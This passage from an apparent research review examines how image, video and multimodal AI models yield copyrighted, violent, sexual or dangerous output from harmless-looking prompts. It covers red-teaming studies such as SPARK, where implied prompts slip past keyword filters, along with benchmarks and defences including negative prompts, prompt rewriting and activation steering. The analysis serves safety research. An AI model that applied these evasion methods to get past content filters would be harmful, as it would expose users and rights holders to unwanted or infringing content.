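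When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each name, only 8 of the 50 characters appeared, and with three random letters replaced, only one did. A human reader can often still guess a name with one wrong letter, but hardly anyone has captioned a picture of the character with that particular misspelling, so the generator had little co-occurrence to learn from. Common misspellings, which people do write in captions, might work better. Adding unrelated words such as "dancing" to the correct name made little difference.

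For this generator, correctly spelled, harmless words are therefore a bigger problem for exact-match filters than random misspellings, which matter less than the earlier example of "strom" and "storm" might suggest.

### Rewriting prompts and steering away from characters

He and colleagues tested two remedies that leave the model unchanged. For the first, prompt rewriting, they gave GPT-4 a version of the instructions that ChatGPT apparently used for DALL·E 3, including one to replace copyrighted characters with different ones. When the original prompt was a character's name, rewriting reduced the number of copyrighted characters in the images from 30 to 14.

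A rewritten prompt can still produce a character because it removes the name but keeps other words associated with the character. In one example, the name "Mario" became a long description of a man with a moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. On average, rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained 0.67 of the five words most strongly linked to it in captions, compared with 0.39 for those that avoided it. The difference is modest, but it is in the direction expected if association explains the failures.

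The second remedy is a negative prompt, a text that describes what the picture should not contain. In classifier-free guidance, the negative prompt n takes the place of the empty prompt:

ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t, n) + γ [ ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, n) ]

Under the same approximation as before, the generator then favours pictures according to

p̃(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) × [ p(x | c) / p(x | n) ]^(γ − 1)

Pictures that are typical of the negative prompt have a large p(x | n), so the formula makes them less likely. Suppose the odds of a stormy picture to a calm one are 1:9 under the prompt "a lighthouse" and 9:1 under the negative prompt "storm". At γ = 2, the formula multiplies the original odds of 1/9 by (1/9) / 9, which gives 1:729. Real generators follow the formula only loosely, so the actual reduction could be much smaller.

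If the prompt and the negative prompt are the same, the difference in square brackets is zero and only the ordinary prediction for the prompt remains. A user who types just "Mario" therefore still gets a prediction for "Mario", even if the operator has added "Mario" as a negative prompt. This may be why negative prompts worked much better after the prompt was rewritten. The table gives the average number of characters, out of 50, that He and colleagues detected in three runs with Playground v2.5.

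| Negative prompt | Prompt is the name | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" and ten associated words | 23.3 | 7.0 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The character's name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The phrase "copyrighted character" did not help at all. People rarely use it to caption a picture of Mario, so the generator probably never learned to connect the two. Adding ten associated words to the phrase worked about as well as using the character's name. An instruction to such a generator has to use words that its training captions link to the unwanted content, and those words may not include legal terms.

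The pictures still fitted the request. He and colleagues measured this by having another model check whether each picture showed a general feature of the character, such as "a cartoon mouse" for Mickey Mouse. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.75 with no remedy to 0.81 with rewriting and the full negative prompt. Prompts with badly misspelled names, which produced mostly unrelated pictures, scored 0.33. The measure counts a different cartoon mouse as a success, so it is a better guide to whether the picture would satisfy someone who wanted a mouse than someone who wanted Mickey.

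The combination also worked on three other open image generators, where two to five characters remained. On the video generator, VideoFusion, the number fell from 28 to 11.

All these figures are for requests that originally named the character, which a keyword filter could have caught. He and colleagues also ran a smaller test on prompts without names, in which they added the character's name as a negative prompt. The number of characters that appeared fell from 21 to 10 (about 51%) with descriptions, and from about 20 to 12 (about 37%) with five words chosen from captions. The full combination had achieved an 86% reduction on requests that named the character. The remedy was therefore weaker where a keyword filter cannot help, although the smaller test left out the rewriting and the associated words.

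Even that result depends on the operator knowing which character to avoid. This is easy when the prompt contains a name, but with "videogame, plumber" somebody has to predict that the generator will draw Mario. He et al. tested two classifiers on a simpler task, detecting whether a prompt suggests any copyrighted character. A language model caught 94% of 200 character descriptions and wrongly flagged 3% of 200 ordinary prompts. A search through a database of descriptions caught 91% and wrongly flagged 4%. Full descriptions contain much more information than two generic words, so these rates are probably too optimistic for the shortest prompts.

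False alarms would also outnumber correct flags if few requests involve characters. If 100 of 10,000 prompts suggest a character, the language model would flag about 94 of those and 329 of the others. Most rejections would then be mistakes if the service rejected every flagged prompt. The mistakes would do little damage if the service only added a negative prompt, since steering a picture of a kitchen away from Mario hardly changes the picture.

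### Violent and sexual pictures from harmless prompts

Users can also get violent or sexual pictures that they did not request. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early collection of relevant prompts, I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). The team searched Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, for terms related to seven kinds of harmful content and collected prompts that users had written.

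*ART* (2024) applied the same approach on a larger scale. It used 81 search terms, about three times as many as I2P, and collected 1,000 prompts for each. It kept a prompt only if none of three text classifiers flagged it and at least one of three image classifiers flagged its picture. This left 15,607 prompts, including 2,020 in the violence category and 1,075 in the sexual category.

Prompts that a text classifier rates harmless but that produce pictures an image classifier flags are therefore not isolated cases, though their number is hard to interpret. The rule was strict about prompts but lenient about pictures, since a false alarm from any one of the three image classifiers was enough to count a picture as harmful. The researchers also searched specifically for harmful subjects, so the collection can't show how often an ordinary request goes wrong. Some of the prompts may also describe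 something harmful in wording that the text classifiers missed, which would be paraphrase rather than association.

The same researchers then trained a language model and a vision-language model to revise prompts so that the text stayed harmless while the images became harmful. They report success rates of 56%, 58% and 63% on three popular open generators. Someone who deliberately searches for harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful images can therefore find them easily, but a person who isn't looking would encounter them much less often.

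Low rates can still matter to a large service. If one picture in 100,000 were unexpectedly gory, most users would never see one, but a service that produced ten million pictures a day would produce 100 gory ones. To estimate such a rate, a researcher would need a random sample of prompts from real use, and neither I2P nor *ART* is based on one.

### Generators built on language models

These studies used generators with fairly simple text encoders. Some newer systems generate images with a language model, which can follow longer and less direct requests. This could make them safer, because they might better recognize what a user does not want, but it could also make them riskier, because they recognize hints.

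In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five open generators of this newer type with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version. They switched off all external safety filters and generated ten pictures with each model for each of 1,184 prompts. To classify the pictures, they used OpenAI's moderation service, which had agreed with human labels on 89% of a sample.

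The newer generators usually produced more unsafe pictures. On a set of long, detailed prompts, the two diffusion models had average rates of 28% and 20%, while the newer ones ranged from 30% to 61%.

Part of this difference reflects image quality rather than safety. Diffusion models often responded to complicated prompts with garbled shapes or pictures of text, and the moderation service labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures for unsafe prompts as safe. To measure how often this happened, Leng and colleagues took 50 complicated prompts and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures 80% of the time for the unsafe versions and 76% for the harmless ones. The Turbo version did so 66% and 67% of the time, respectively, and none of the newer generators exceeded 6%.

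A rough correction for damaged pictures changes the comparison considerably. The 50 prompts came from a set of 500 based on posts from the forum 4chan. On the full set, a second image classifier flagged 1.2% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures and 7.6% of Turbo's. If damaged pictures were as common in the full set as in the sample of 50, and all of them counted as safe, the rates among intact pictures would be about 6% and 22%. Turbo's rate would then be higher than those of four of the five newer generators, which ranged from 8% to 14%, but lower than the 39% of the fifth, VILA-U. The correction may be too large, because Leng and colleagues chose the 50 prompts for their complex language, but it shows how much of the two models' apparent safety could come from failing to draw anything.

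The results also depend on the choice of classifier. With the second classifier, which agreed less often with human labels, Janus, one of the newer generators, did better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on two of the five prompt sets.

The prompts also limit what the comparison can show about learned associations. Most were openly unsafe, so they mainly test whether a generator can draw what the user requests. The 220 prompts from I2P are a closer test of unrequested content. Leng and colleagues also tested the generators with an output classifier that removed some of the pictures before the final judgement. On the I2P prompts, 2% to 3% of the diffusion models' pictures were still unsafe after this step, compared with 5% to 17% for the newer generators. Without a rate of damaged pictures for these prompts, it isn't clear how much of that gap is due to better understanding.

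Better understanding widens the range of prompts that produce unsafe pictures. When Leng and colleagues translated one set of prompts into Chinese, the diffusion models produced no unsafe pictures, because their output was damaged or unrelated to the text. Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U still produced unsafe pictures in 18% to 24% of cases. An English word list would not have matched anything in those prompts. Two of the newer generators also understood a vulgar expression for a run-down place and drew filthy, decaying surroundings, while the diffusion models drew what the words literally describe. This is closer to paraphrase than to association, since a human reader would understand the expression in the same way.

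Leng and colleagues wrote ten prompts for sexually explicit images without specifying anyone's gender, and human annotators recorded the apparent gender of the people in the pictures. Women appeared in 80% of cases for Bagel, 56% for Janus and 18% for Janus Pro. Janus Pro is a larger version of Janus trained on more data, yet its results differ more from Janus's than Bagel's do. There were only 100 pictures per model, but the gap of 38 percentage points between Janus and Janus Pro is too large to be sampling error if the pictures are roughly independent. An operator who has measured one model's associations therefore can't assume that the next version will have the same ones.

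### Generic prompts in court

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a subscription service that generates images and videos, in a California federal court in June 2025. Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. Many of the prompts in the complaints name a character, but both complaints also include generic prompts. According to *The Media Empire Strikes Back*, the law firm Sterne Kessler's summary of the first suit, the prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced a copyrighted character. Warner Bros. Discovery's complaint, *WBE v. Midjourney* (2025), alleges that "classic comic book superhero battle" produced characters such as Superman, Batman and Flash.

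Warner Bros. Discovery lists three measures that other services have taken: leaving protected works out of the training data, rejecting prompts that request protected characters, and screening the finished images and videos. Blocking a list of characters' names is a form of the second measure, and it would let both generic prompts through. An operator could add "superhero" to the list, but that would also block prompts for superheroes that users had invented.

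The complaints include pictures but not the number of attempts it took to get them. The number matters because a rare result becomes likely after enough attempts. If a prompt produced Superman in 5% of pictures, someone who generated 60 would have a 95% chance of getting him at least once. Midjourney asked for all the prompts the studios had tried, including those left out of the complaints. In June 2026 the court refused, on the grounds that the unused prompts were part of the lawyers' preparation for the case. Tushnet (2026) objects in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* that the refusal makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get the model to produce a protected character.

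The court considered the unused prompts negligible compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The two sides were already working out how to sample those prompts statistically. Such a sample could be better evidence than anything either side has selected by hand, because it would reflect what subscribers typed. But if the parties identify relevant prompts by searching for characters' names, they will miss the generic prompts that produce characters by association.

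The case may also let experts examine the training data directly. On September 29, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the data behind versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The data includes captions and goes to the studios' outside lawyers and experts. Those experts could count how often "superhero" and Superman appear together in the pictures and captions that Midjourney used, whereas He and colleagues had to use a public collection as a stand-in for their generators' training data.

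The court has not yet decided whether Midjourney infringed copyright. In July 2026 the company asked the judge to dismiss the claim of contributory infringement, or responsibility for infringement by others, citing a March Supreme Court ruling that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney argues that there is no evidence it encouraged users to produce copyrighted material, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The request was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors.

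The studios also claim that Midjourney infringes directly, and generic prompts probably help them more with that claim. It is harder to argue that a subscriber chose Batman if they typed "superhero battle" than if they typed "Batman".

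## Video generators: what sounds and settings imply

Unlike an image generator, a video generator has to produce several seconds of events, and most prompts describe only some of them. Suppose a user asks for a video of a pianist finishing a concert to loud applause. The prompt doesn't mention an audience, but applause comes from people, so the video may well show rows of them clapping. Settings and moods can also imply things the prompt leaves out. If the lights go out at a birthday party and everyone starts singing, viewers expect a cake with candles and then someone blowing them out.

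Sounds and settings are cues like the ones that affect images, but they can affect more things in a video. If a prompt describes a cause or its effect, the generator may add the other. Many newer generators also produce a soundtrack, which can contain unrequested content. Even so, a video with applause for a pianist may never show the audience, because the applause fits just as well if the camera stays on the pianist.

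### Events that the prompt leaves out

*VideoVerse* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how well video generators show events that a prompt implies but doesn't state. One prompt describes only a fragile egg falling from a height onto a hard floor, and the generator has to show the egg cracking. Other prompts require general knowledge, for instance that a lake at −20 °C should be frozen. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered yes/no questions about each video. It was not given the prompt, since such models sometimes report things only because the prompt mentions them. On a sample of questions, its answers matched those of human volunteers more than 90% of the time.

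The table compares questions about what the prompt states, such as an object's colour or position, with questions about what it only implies.

| Generator | Stated content correct | Implied content correct |
|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX1.5 | 68% | 45% |
| Wan2.2 | 74% | 52% |
| Hailuo | 80% | 62% |
| Veo-3 | 80% | 72% |
| Sora-2 | 77% | 77% |

The generators differed much more on implied content than on stated content. Customers usually want a model to fill in missing details well, and developers work towards this. The test suite in ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) includes a rating for whether a model can turn a vague or brief prompt into a coherent and engaging plot. But the more a generator adds, the less the words of the prompt reveal about the video. Upgrading the generator could therefore make a keyword filter less effective, even if the keyword list and the users' prompts stay the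 same.

Wang and colleagues counted additions that everyone would expect, but generators also add familiar things that the user has ruled out. In *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, Kang and Zwicker (2026) tested Mochi, an open video generator, on prompts for unusual combinations, such as a snowy beach, and prompts that excluded something, such as a highway at sunset with no vehicles. Mochi failed on 47% of the unusual combinations, typically by producing the common version, and on 37% of the exclusions. Every prompt came from a test suite meant to provoke failures, so ordinary requests would fail less often.

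Stronger classifier-free guidance reduced the failure rate for unusual combinations to 30%, but it did not help with exclusions, repairing 17% of the failures when simply generating the video again repaired 25%. Kang and Zwicker suggest that mentioning vehicles pushes the model towards vehicles, even after the word "no". Their evidence for this is fairly weak, because the correlation between failure and how strongly the model reacted to the excluded thing was only 0.09 to 0.29 across three generators. If they are right, the earlier example of over-refusal is less clear-cut, because a video of "a lighthouse with no storm in sight" might have contained a storm anyway.

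### Hearing birds and reporting trees

Audio-visual language models provide independent evidence that models link sounds with sights. These models take a video with its soundtrack as input and answer questions about it in text. They sometimes answer that the source of a sound is visible when it isn't. Researchers call these errors hallucinations.

*The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (Leng, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a video with thunder on the soundtrack and dark clouds outside a window. Models reported lightning, though none was visible. A model may likewise report trees after hearing birdsong. In tests of three open models, false reports were more common for things that often appear together in captions. Adding noise to the thunder video's soundtrack made the false report of lightning less likely, which suggests that the sound was responsible, at least in that video.

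In *AVHBench*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) asked models whether something was visible in a video. In half the cases it was audible but out of view. Six early models answered between 18% and 59% of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 50%. Those scores alone are poor evidence of a learned association, because one of the models, Video-LLaMA, answered "yes" to almost every question and would have done so regardless of the sound. A second test gives better evidence. Five of the six models improved by 2 to 28 percentage points on the same questions when the researchers removed the sound.

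Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. *PACD* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) reported scores of 69% to 81% for four open models on the same task, without any special correction. Spoken words can also mislead models about what is in the picture. In *SVHalluc* (2026), open models often did little better than guessing when asked to match speech with what was shown, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

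Mi, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, took only questions that models had answered incorrectly and removed the sound if the question was about the picture, or the picture if it was about the sound. This corrected 32% to 46% of the errors on Kim and colleagues' questions and 53% to 74% on those of Leng, Xing and colleagues. These figures probably overstate the effect, because any change to a wrong answer on a yes/no question makes it right. But Mi and colleagues also built a correction method on this idea, and its accuracy figures reflect any right answers it made wrong. On questions about whether something was visible despite a misleading soundtrack, the method raised one model's accuracy from 72% to 90%. Sound therefore seems to cause a good share of the false sightings.

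Pictures usually influence reported sounds more than sounds influence reported pictures. In tests by Leng, Xing and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly denied seeing the absent source of a sound 86.5% of the time, but correctly denied hearing a silent object only 36.5% of the time. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026) reports a similar reliance on the picture in answers to 1,000 questions about first-person videos.

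In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) replaced the soundtracks of some videos with unrelated ones and asked a model to describe the visuals and sounds. Its score for describing the sounds fell from 60% to 23%, although the correct sounds were still detectable in its internal calculations. Blocking visual information in the model's later layers improved its descriptions of sound.

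### Described sounds and generated sounds

These models answer questions about real sounds, whereas a video generator usually receives only a description of a sound. The word "applause" can lead the generator to show an audience, even if it was never trained on audio, because captions containing that word often accompany videos of audiences.

Generators that produce a soundtrack may have a second route, because the sound can influence the picture while both are being generated. In *Beyond Co-Generation*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in four open generators, including LTX-2. They generated 100 videos from each vague prompt, such as "A person is playing a musical instrument." One classifier then identified the instrument from the picture, and another identified it from the sound.

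Some matches occur by chance. If half of the pictures and half of the soundtracks featured a guitar, and the rest a violin, random pairing would give a match half the time. Jung and colleagues measured this chance level by pairing pictures with soundtracks from other runs of the same prompt. In most of the generators, the real pairs matched hardly more often than the random ones, so the instrument shown was almost independent of the instrument heard.

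When the researchers specified the instrument for only the picture or only the sound, the other followed it somewhat more often in LTX-2 and its successor, but hardly at all in the other two generators. In open models like these, words in the prompt are therefore probably a much stronger source of unnamed content than the soundtrack. An operator also has to check both outputs, since a harmless picture can come with harmful sound.

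### A direct test with forbidden content

The most direct evidence about forbidden content comes from *SPARK* (Ying, Chen and colleagues, 2025), first posted in November 2025 under the name VEIL. The researchers selected 700 requests for forbidden content from an existing safety benchmark, 50 in each of 14 categories, and compared each request with a prompt intended to imply the same content without naming it. They tested four commercial and three open video generators and reported the attack success rate, the share of attempts that GPT-4 judged to have produced forbidden content.

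On the commercial generators, direct requests succeeded 28% to 35% of the time on average and implied requests 52% to 60%. On the open ones, direct requests succeeded 42% to 49% of the time and implied requests 45% to 55%. The commercial services had safety filters, which implied requests partly avoided, and this probably explains most of the wider gap there. However, each direct request got only one attempt, while Ying and colleagues generated five or six videos on average for each implied request, so some of the advantage may come from the extra attempts.

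They also tested a strict word list on one commercial generator, Hailuo, which did not appear to check prompts itself. The test covered 45 requests, 15 in each of three categories.

| | Without the word list | With the word list |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 48.9% | 6.7% |
| Implied requests | 86.7% | 80.0% |

The list reduced the successful direct requests from 22 to 3 and the successful implied ones from 39 to 36. This contrast is too large to be chance, even in such a small test, and is what one would expect if the list can only catch words. The 80% is less certain, because 45 requests give a margin of error from about 66% to 89% and because the test used the three categories in which implied requests had worked best on Hailuo. The test also included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't show how many of those the list would have rejected.

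Checking the meaning of the prompts was more effective. When GPT-4 screened them first, implied requests succeeded on average 14% to 30% of the time across the four commercial generators. Some of the prompts must therefore have contained enough information for a careful reader to recognise the intention. Those cases are closer to paraphrase than to association, and the study doesn't separate the two.

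### How reliable the success rates are

The success rates vary more between experiments than they should. Ying and colleagues used a smaller sample of 15 requests per category for several follow-up experiments. With the same default settings, implied requests succeeded 34% to 48% of the time on the commercial generators, 12 to 24 percentage points below the main results. Sampling error can't explain gaps this large with 210 requests. Rates for single categories also differ. On Hailuo, the success rate for violence was 80% in the word-list test and 53% in another experiment, though with 15 requests in each, that difference could be chance. If the lower figures are right, a third or more of the implied requests still succeeded.

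The use of GPT-4 as the judge is another source of uncertainty. It received one frame per second of each five-second video, along with the original prompt. It was instructed to judge the frames and not the prompt, but the prompt may still have influenced its judgments. In the test with copyrighted characters, GPT-4V was less accurate when the question named the character. Wang and colleagues withheld the prompt from their judge to avoid this problem.

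Ying and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human judges and found a correlation of 0.986, but they calculated it from each category's average success rate. If GPT-4 had overstated the success rate by ten points in every category, the correlation would have been just as high. Measuring how often GPT-4 and the human judges agreed on individual videos would be a better check.

Implied requests were much less successful for public figures (20% to 28% on the commercial generators) and copyrighted material (16% to 28%). A general cue may be enough to suggest a fight, but singling out one person or character takes more specific cues. Filters are probably not the main reason, because direct requests in these two categories succeeded at most 8% of the time even on the open generators. Those models may draw particular people and characters badly. The scoring may also matter, since an older video generator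 produced 28 of 50 characters when He and colleagues prompted it with the characters' names.

### Causes and companions

Ying and colleagues also offer a formula for how the parts of a prompt combine. For an outcome F and three parts a, b and c, it has the form

p(F | a, b, c) ∝ p(F | a) × p(F | b) × p(F | c)

The paper attributes its formula to the chain rule of probability, but in the chain rule each factor depends on the parts before it. Multiplying separate factors assumes that the parts are conditionally independent, and even then the right side has to be divided by p(F)². In the earlier example, where three independent cues raised a probability from 0.1% to 50%, the formula taken literally would give about one in a million, which is lower than the 0.1% with no cues. The formula therefore can't support the claim that the parts reinforce each other, though the measured success rates don't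 depend on it.

A second theoretical claim is that video generators have learned causal links between sounds and visible events. Success rates fell when Ying and colleagues removed parts of the prompts, so those parts affected the videos. These results do not establish the stronger claim that a generator infers what must have caused a sound, because co-occurrence would also explain them. A model can learn that applause goes with audiences without learning that audiences make the noise. Some of the generators had probably never learned from sound at all, since Ying and colleagues tested Seedance 1.0 and ByteDance Seed dates synchronised sound in the series to version 1.5.

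Evidence from other models also favours co-occurrence over a causal explanation. Birdsong can lead a model to report trees, even though trees don't cause birdsong. A generator that had learned how instruments make sounds would be unlikely to combine a picture of a violin with the sound of a trumpet, yet the open generators that Jung and colleagues tested mismatched instruments about as often as expected by chance. The cracking egg fits a causal explanation better, but co-occurrence could also explain it, because most videos of eggs falling onto hard floors presumably show them breaking.

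A fairer test would compare the cause of a sound, such as church bells for ringing, with something that only tends to accompany it, such as pigeons. If bells and pigeons had the same PMI with "ringing" in the training captions, a model that relied only on co-occurrence should add both about equally often, while one that inferred causes should add more bells. If a generator does infer causes, an operator who uses caption counts to predict what it will add could miss an event inferred from cues that never appeared together in its training data.

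## Multimodal language models: harmless text with a harmless image

A generator can cause harm by producing something that the prompt did not name. A vision-language model that answers in text can also cause harm by taking a request at face value. Suppose someone with very cold hands uploads a photograph of a fire and asks for the warmest spot to put their hands. The question and the photograph are both harmless, but a model that recommends the fire gives dangerous advice.

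This is an example of compositional harm, which arises from combining parts that are each harmless alone. Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) use it in *Compositional Unalignment* to explain why such cases are difficult. Neither part contains anything dangerous to detect, so the model has to infer the hazard from the two together.

The learned association between fire and warmth makes the careless answer likely, but a model needs the association between fire and burns to detect the problem. An operator could weaken the link between lighthouses and storms in an image generator and lose little. Weakening the link between fire and burns would make a model more dangerous, and weakening the link between fire and warmth would make it worse at ordinary questions about heating. The model needs both links, and it has to apply the right one to what the user plans to do.

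Blocking the request is also a poor solution, because the person still has cold hands. A good answer warns against touching the fire and suggests something safer, such as a blanket.

Checking the question and the photograph separately has the same weakness as checking cues one at a time. If 1,000 users ask where to put cold hands and only 20 attach a photograph of an open fire, a rule that rejects the question will block 980 harmless requests to prevent 20 dangerous ones.

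### The SIUO benchmark

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) describes SIUO, an early benchmark for this problem. The benchmark has 269 picture-and-question pairs covering nine areas, such as dangerous behaviour, privacy and religion. One of the dangers is flying a kite near power lines.

People wrote 167 of the pairs. For the rest, the researchers asked GPT-4o to write questions about 2,000 randomly chosen photographs. It refused about half the time, and human reviewers rejected most of the questions it did write, which left 102. These were easier for some models. Gemini 1.5 gave safe answers to 75% of them, compared with 52% of the pairs written by people.

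The researchers also ran the inputs through the safety filters of two commercial services, which rated 94.8% and 96.0% of them harmless. This was intended, since the benchmark is meant to contain only harmless parts, but it also shows how little such filters can help in these cases.

Human judges then rated 15 models' answers to the 167 human-written pairs. GPT-4V did best, with 53.3% of its answers rated safe, and the median for the other models was 23.7%.

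*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* names three abilities that a safe answer may require. In the kite example, a model has to combine the activity in the question with the power lines in the picture, know that power lines can electrocute people, and work out what could happen if the user followed its advice. Models that did badly at the first also did badly at the other two.

The judges rated usefulness separately from safety. GPT-4V led in safety, but it often refused without offering advice, so it did not lead in answers that were both safe and useful. Gemini 1.5 and LLaVA-34B did best on that combined measure.

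### The same danger in words and in pictures

Newer open models still fail many of these tests. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies "cross-modal safety drift", in which a picture gives a harmless text request a dangerous meaning. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, responded safely 98.3% of the time when the harmful part was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the picture.

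The second figure matches Qwen's score on SIUO, which GPT-4V also scored in 2024. The matching scores don't prove the two models are equally safe, because people judged GPT-4V's answers and an automated method judged Qwen's. SIUO also has 167 questions, so a score of 53% has a margin of error of almost 8 percentage points.

The first figure may overstate how well the model handles explicitly harmful text. Xiao and colleagues also tested the same model on HoliSafe, a benchmark that combines harmful and harmless text and images. It gave unsafe answers 33% of the time when only the text was harmful and 57% of the time when the text and image were both harmless. The gap is in the same direction but about half as large.

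Xiao and colleagues read 200 of the model's unsafe answers to find out what went wrong. In 37% of them, the model did not appear to detect the risk. In one example, the user asked how to invite a musical friend to play a piano duet "with both hands", and the picture suggested that the friend might not be able to use both. The model wrote an ordinary invitation. In the other 63%, the model mentioned the risky element but did not treat it as a risk. For example, it wrote enthusiastic publicity for a challenge to eat 1,000 burgers in 24 hours.

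This classification relies on what the answers mention, so in some of the 37% the model may have recognised the risk internally but left it out of its answer. Still, better object recognition would probably not be enough, because in most of the failures the model identified the relevant object but did not connect it with the danger.

A comparison of the model's internal calculations supports this explanation. Xiao and colleagues paired each of several risky pictures with two versions of the same request, one in openly harmful words and one in harmless words. Inside the model, the two versions were close in meaning, but the harmful wording produced a much stronger tendency to refuse. The model's refusals seem to depend more on harmful words than on the meaning of the whole request.

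They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of the input contributes to a calculation. In requests with openly harmful text, harmful words received 16% of the attention that went to the text. In failed cases with risky pictures, the risky regions received 3% of the attention that went to the picture. These shares aren't directly comparable, because a picture usually consists of many more pieces than a short question, so each piece would receive a small share even if attention were spread equally.

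### Transferring the response to harmful words

If a model reacts properly to harmful words, it may be possible to trigger the same reaction when the danger comes from a picture. The method of Xiao and colleagues starts by calculating

v = average internal state for harmful text − average internal state for risky pictures with harmless text

The first average covers requests that the model refuses, and the second covers requests that it should have refused or answered with a warning. An internal state is a long list of numbers, so v is a list of the same length. Adding v to the model's state at one layer moves it towards the state that harmful text produces.

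A simple shift like this would also make the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers therefore looked for a layer where the shift increased refusals much more for risky requests than for harmless ones. They then adjusted v to preserve its effect on risky requests and reduce its effect on harmless ones. The model's weights did not change.

The table gives the resulting scores on SIUO.

| Model | Safe answers, before → after | Safe and helpful answers, before → after |
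|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53% → 80% | 38% → 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% → 75% | 41% → 70% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31% → 77% | 34% → 61% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 40% → 80% | 39% → 65% |

Larger models were not consistently safer before the change. The figures are a little noisy. Before the change, Gemma-3-12B had a higher share of safe and helpful answers than of safe answers, which is possible only if the two columns come from separate rounds of judging. But the improvements are far larger than that discrepancy, and helpfulness also rose, so the models probably did not simply refuse more often.

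General ability hardly changed either. Of the three tests, MM-Vet is weak evidence for this because Xiao and colleagues used all 217 of its questions to adjust v before reporting the models' scores on it. On the other two, which are better evidence, Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell from 2,390 to 2,389 and from 95.1 to 94.0. A more demanding check would use harmless questions about pictures that contain a hazard, such as how to photograph a campfire, because over-refusal is most likely with such questions.

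The problem extends beyond SIUO's mostly realistic photographs. *Reading Scene States* (2026) tested models on 75 scenes in five visual styles, including pixel art and pencil sketches, and their average failure rate in each style was between 57% and 62%.

### Safer in text than in images

Some multimodal models can produce both text and images, so researchers can compare how safe they are in each form. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such models on 6,802 cases covering seven tasks. Three tasks require a text answer and four require an image, including one in which the harm can be spread over several input images. Three AI models judged the results, and the researchers averaged their verdicts.

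For GPT-5, the paper gives an average attack success rate of 8.1% on text tasks and 33.0% on image tasks. The image figure appears to be a mistake, because GPT-5's rates on the four image tasks (26.4%, 29.0%, 34.8% and 31.3%) average 30.4%. Gemini 2.5's average on text tasks is 32.97%, the same figure the paper gives for GPT-5 on image tasks, so the two may have been confused. Gemini 2.5's average on image tasks is 48.3%.

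Both models were therefore much safer when they answered in text. The exact rates varied by judge, but text answers were safer under all three. GPT-5's average ranged from 3% to 15% on text tasks and from 26% to 34% on image tasks.

Part of the difference may arise because the text and image tasks have different intended outcomes and categories of harm. Tasks within each group share the same intended harmful outcomes, so the three text tasks are comparable with one another, as are the four image tasks. A fully controlled comparison would use requests for the same harmful information, once as text and once as a picture.

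How GPT-5 refused may also help explain the gap. Most refusals on text tasks came from the model itself, which wrote that it could not help, while all refusals on image tasks came from the surrounding system, which blocked the request or returned an error. If the model's own safety training provides most of the protection on text tasks, image generation lacks an important layer of protection.

Among the text tasks, GPT-5 did worst when it received a picture and a question together. Its attack success rate was 12.7%, compared with 6.2% for text alone and 5.5% for the remaining task, which also involves a picture. Gemini 2.5's rate was almost the same for a picture with a question (36.0%) as for text alone (36.4%). Many of UniSAFE's pictures already contain something risky that the question merely refers to, so the harm depends less on combining the picture with the text than it does in SIUO.

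A low rate can also mean that a model can't interpret the request. When given a picture and a question, Show-o, an early open model, produced harmful text in 5.3% of cases, and its more capable successor did so in 39.9%. Lee, Cho and colleagues suggest that the successor's different underlying language model partly explains the increase.

These results cover GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, not the models that OpenAI and Google offer now, so they are better evidence that safety can differ between text and images than of how often current models fail.

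### Questions that give the risk away

Models can also score well on a multimodal safety test without using the pictures. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed a strange result in earlier work, where safety training on text alone seemed to protect vision-language models about as well as training on text with pictures. They suspected that the questions in existing tests already revealed what was dangerous in the pictures.

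A safety classifier judged each picture with its question, and then judged the question alone. In one test, it rated 54.8% of the pairs unsafe, and 54.4% unsafe both with the picture and without it. The difference was below one percentage point in all four tests examined. A model could therefore refuse almost all the unsafe requests in these tests without using the pictures.

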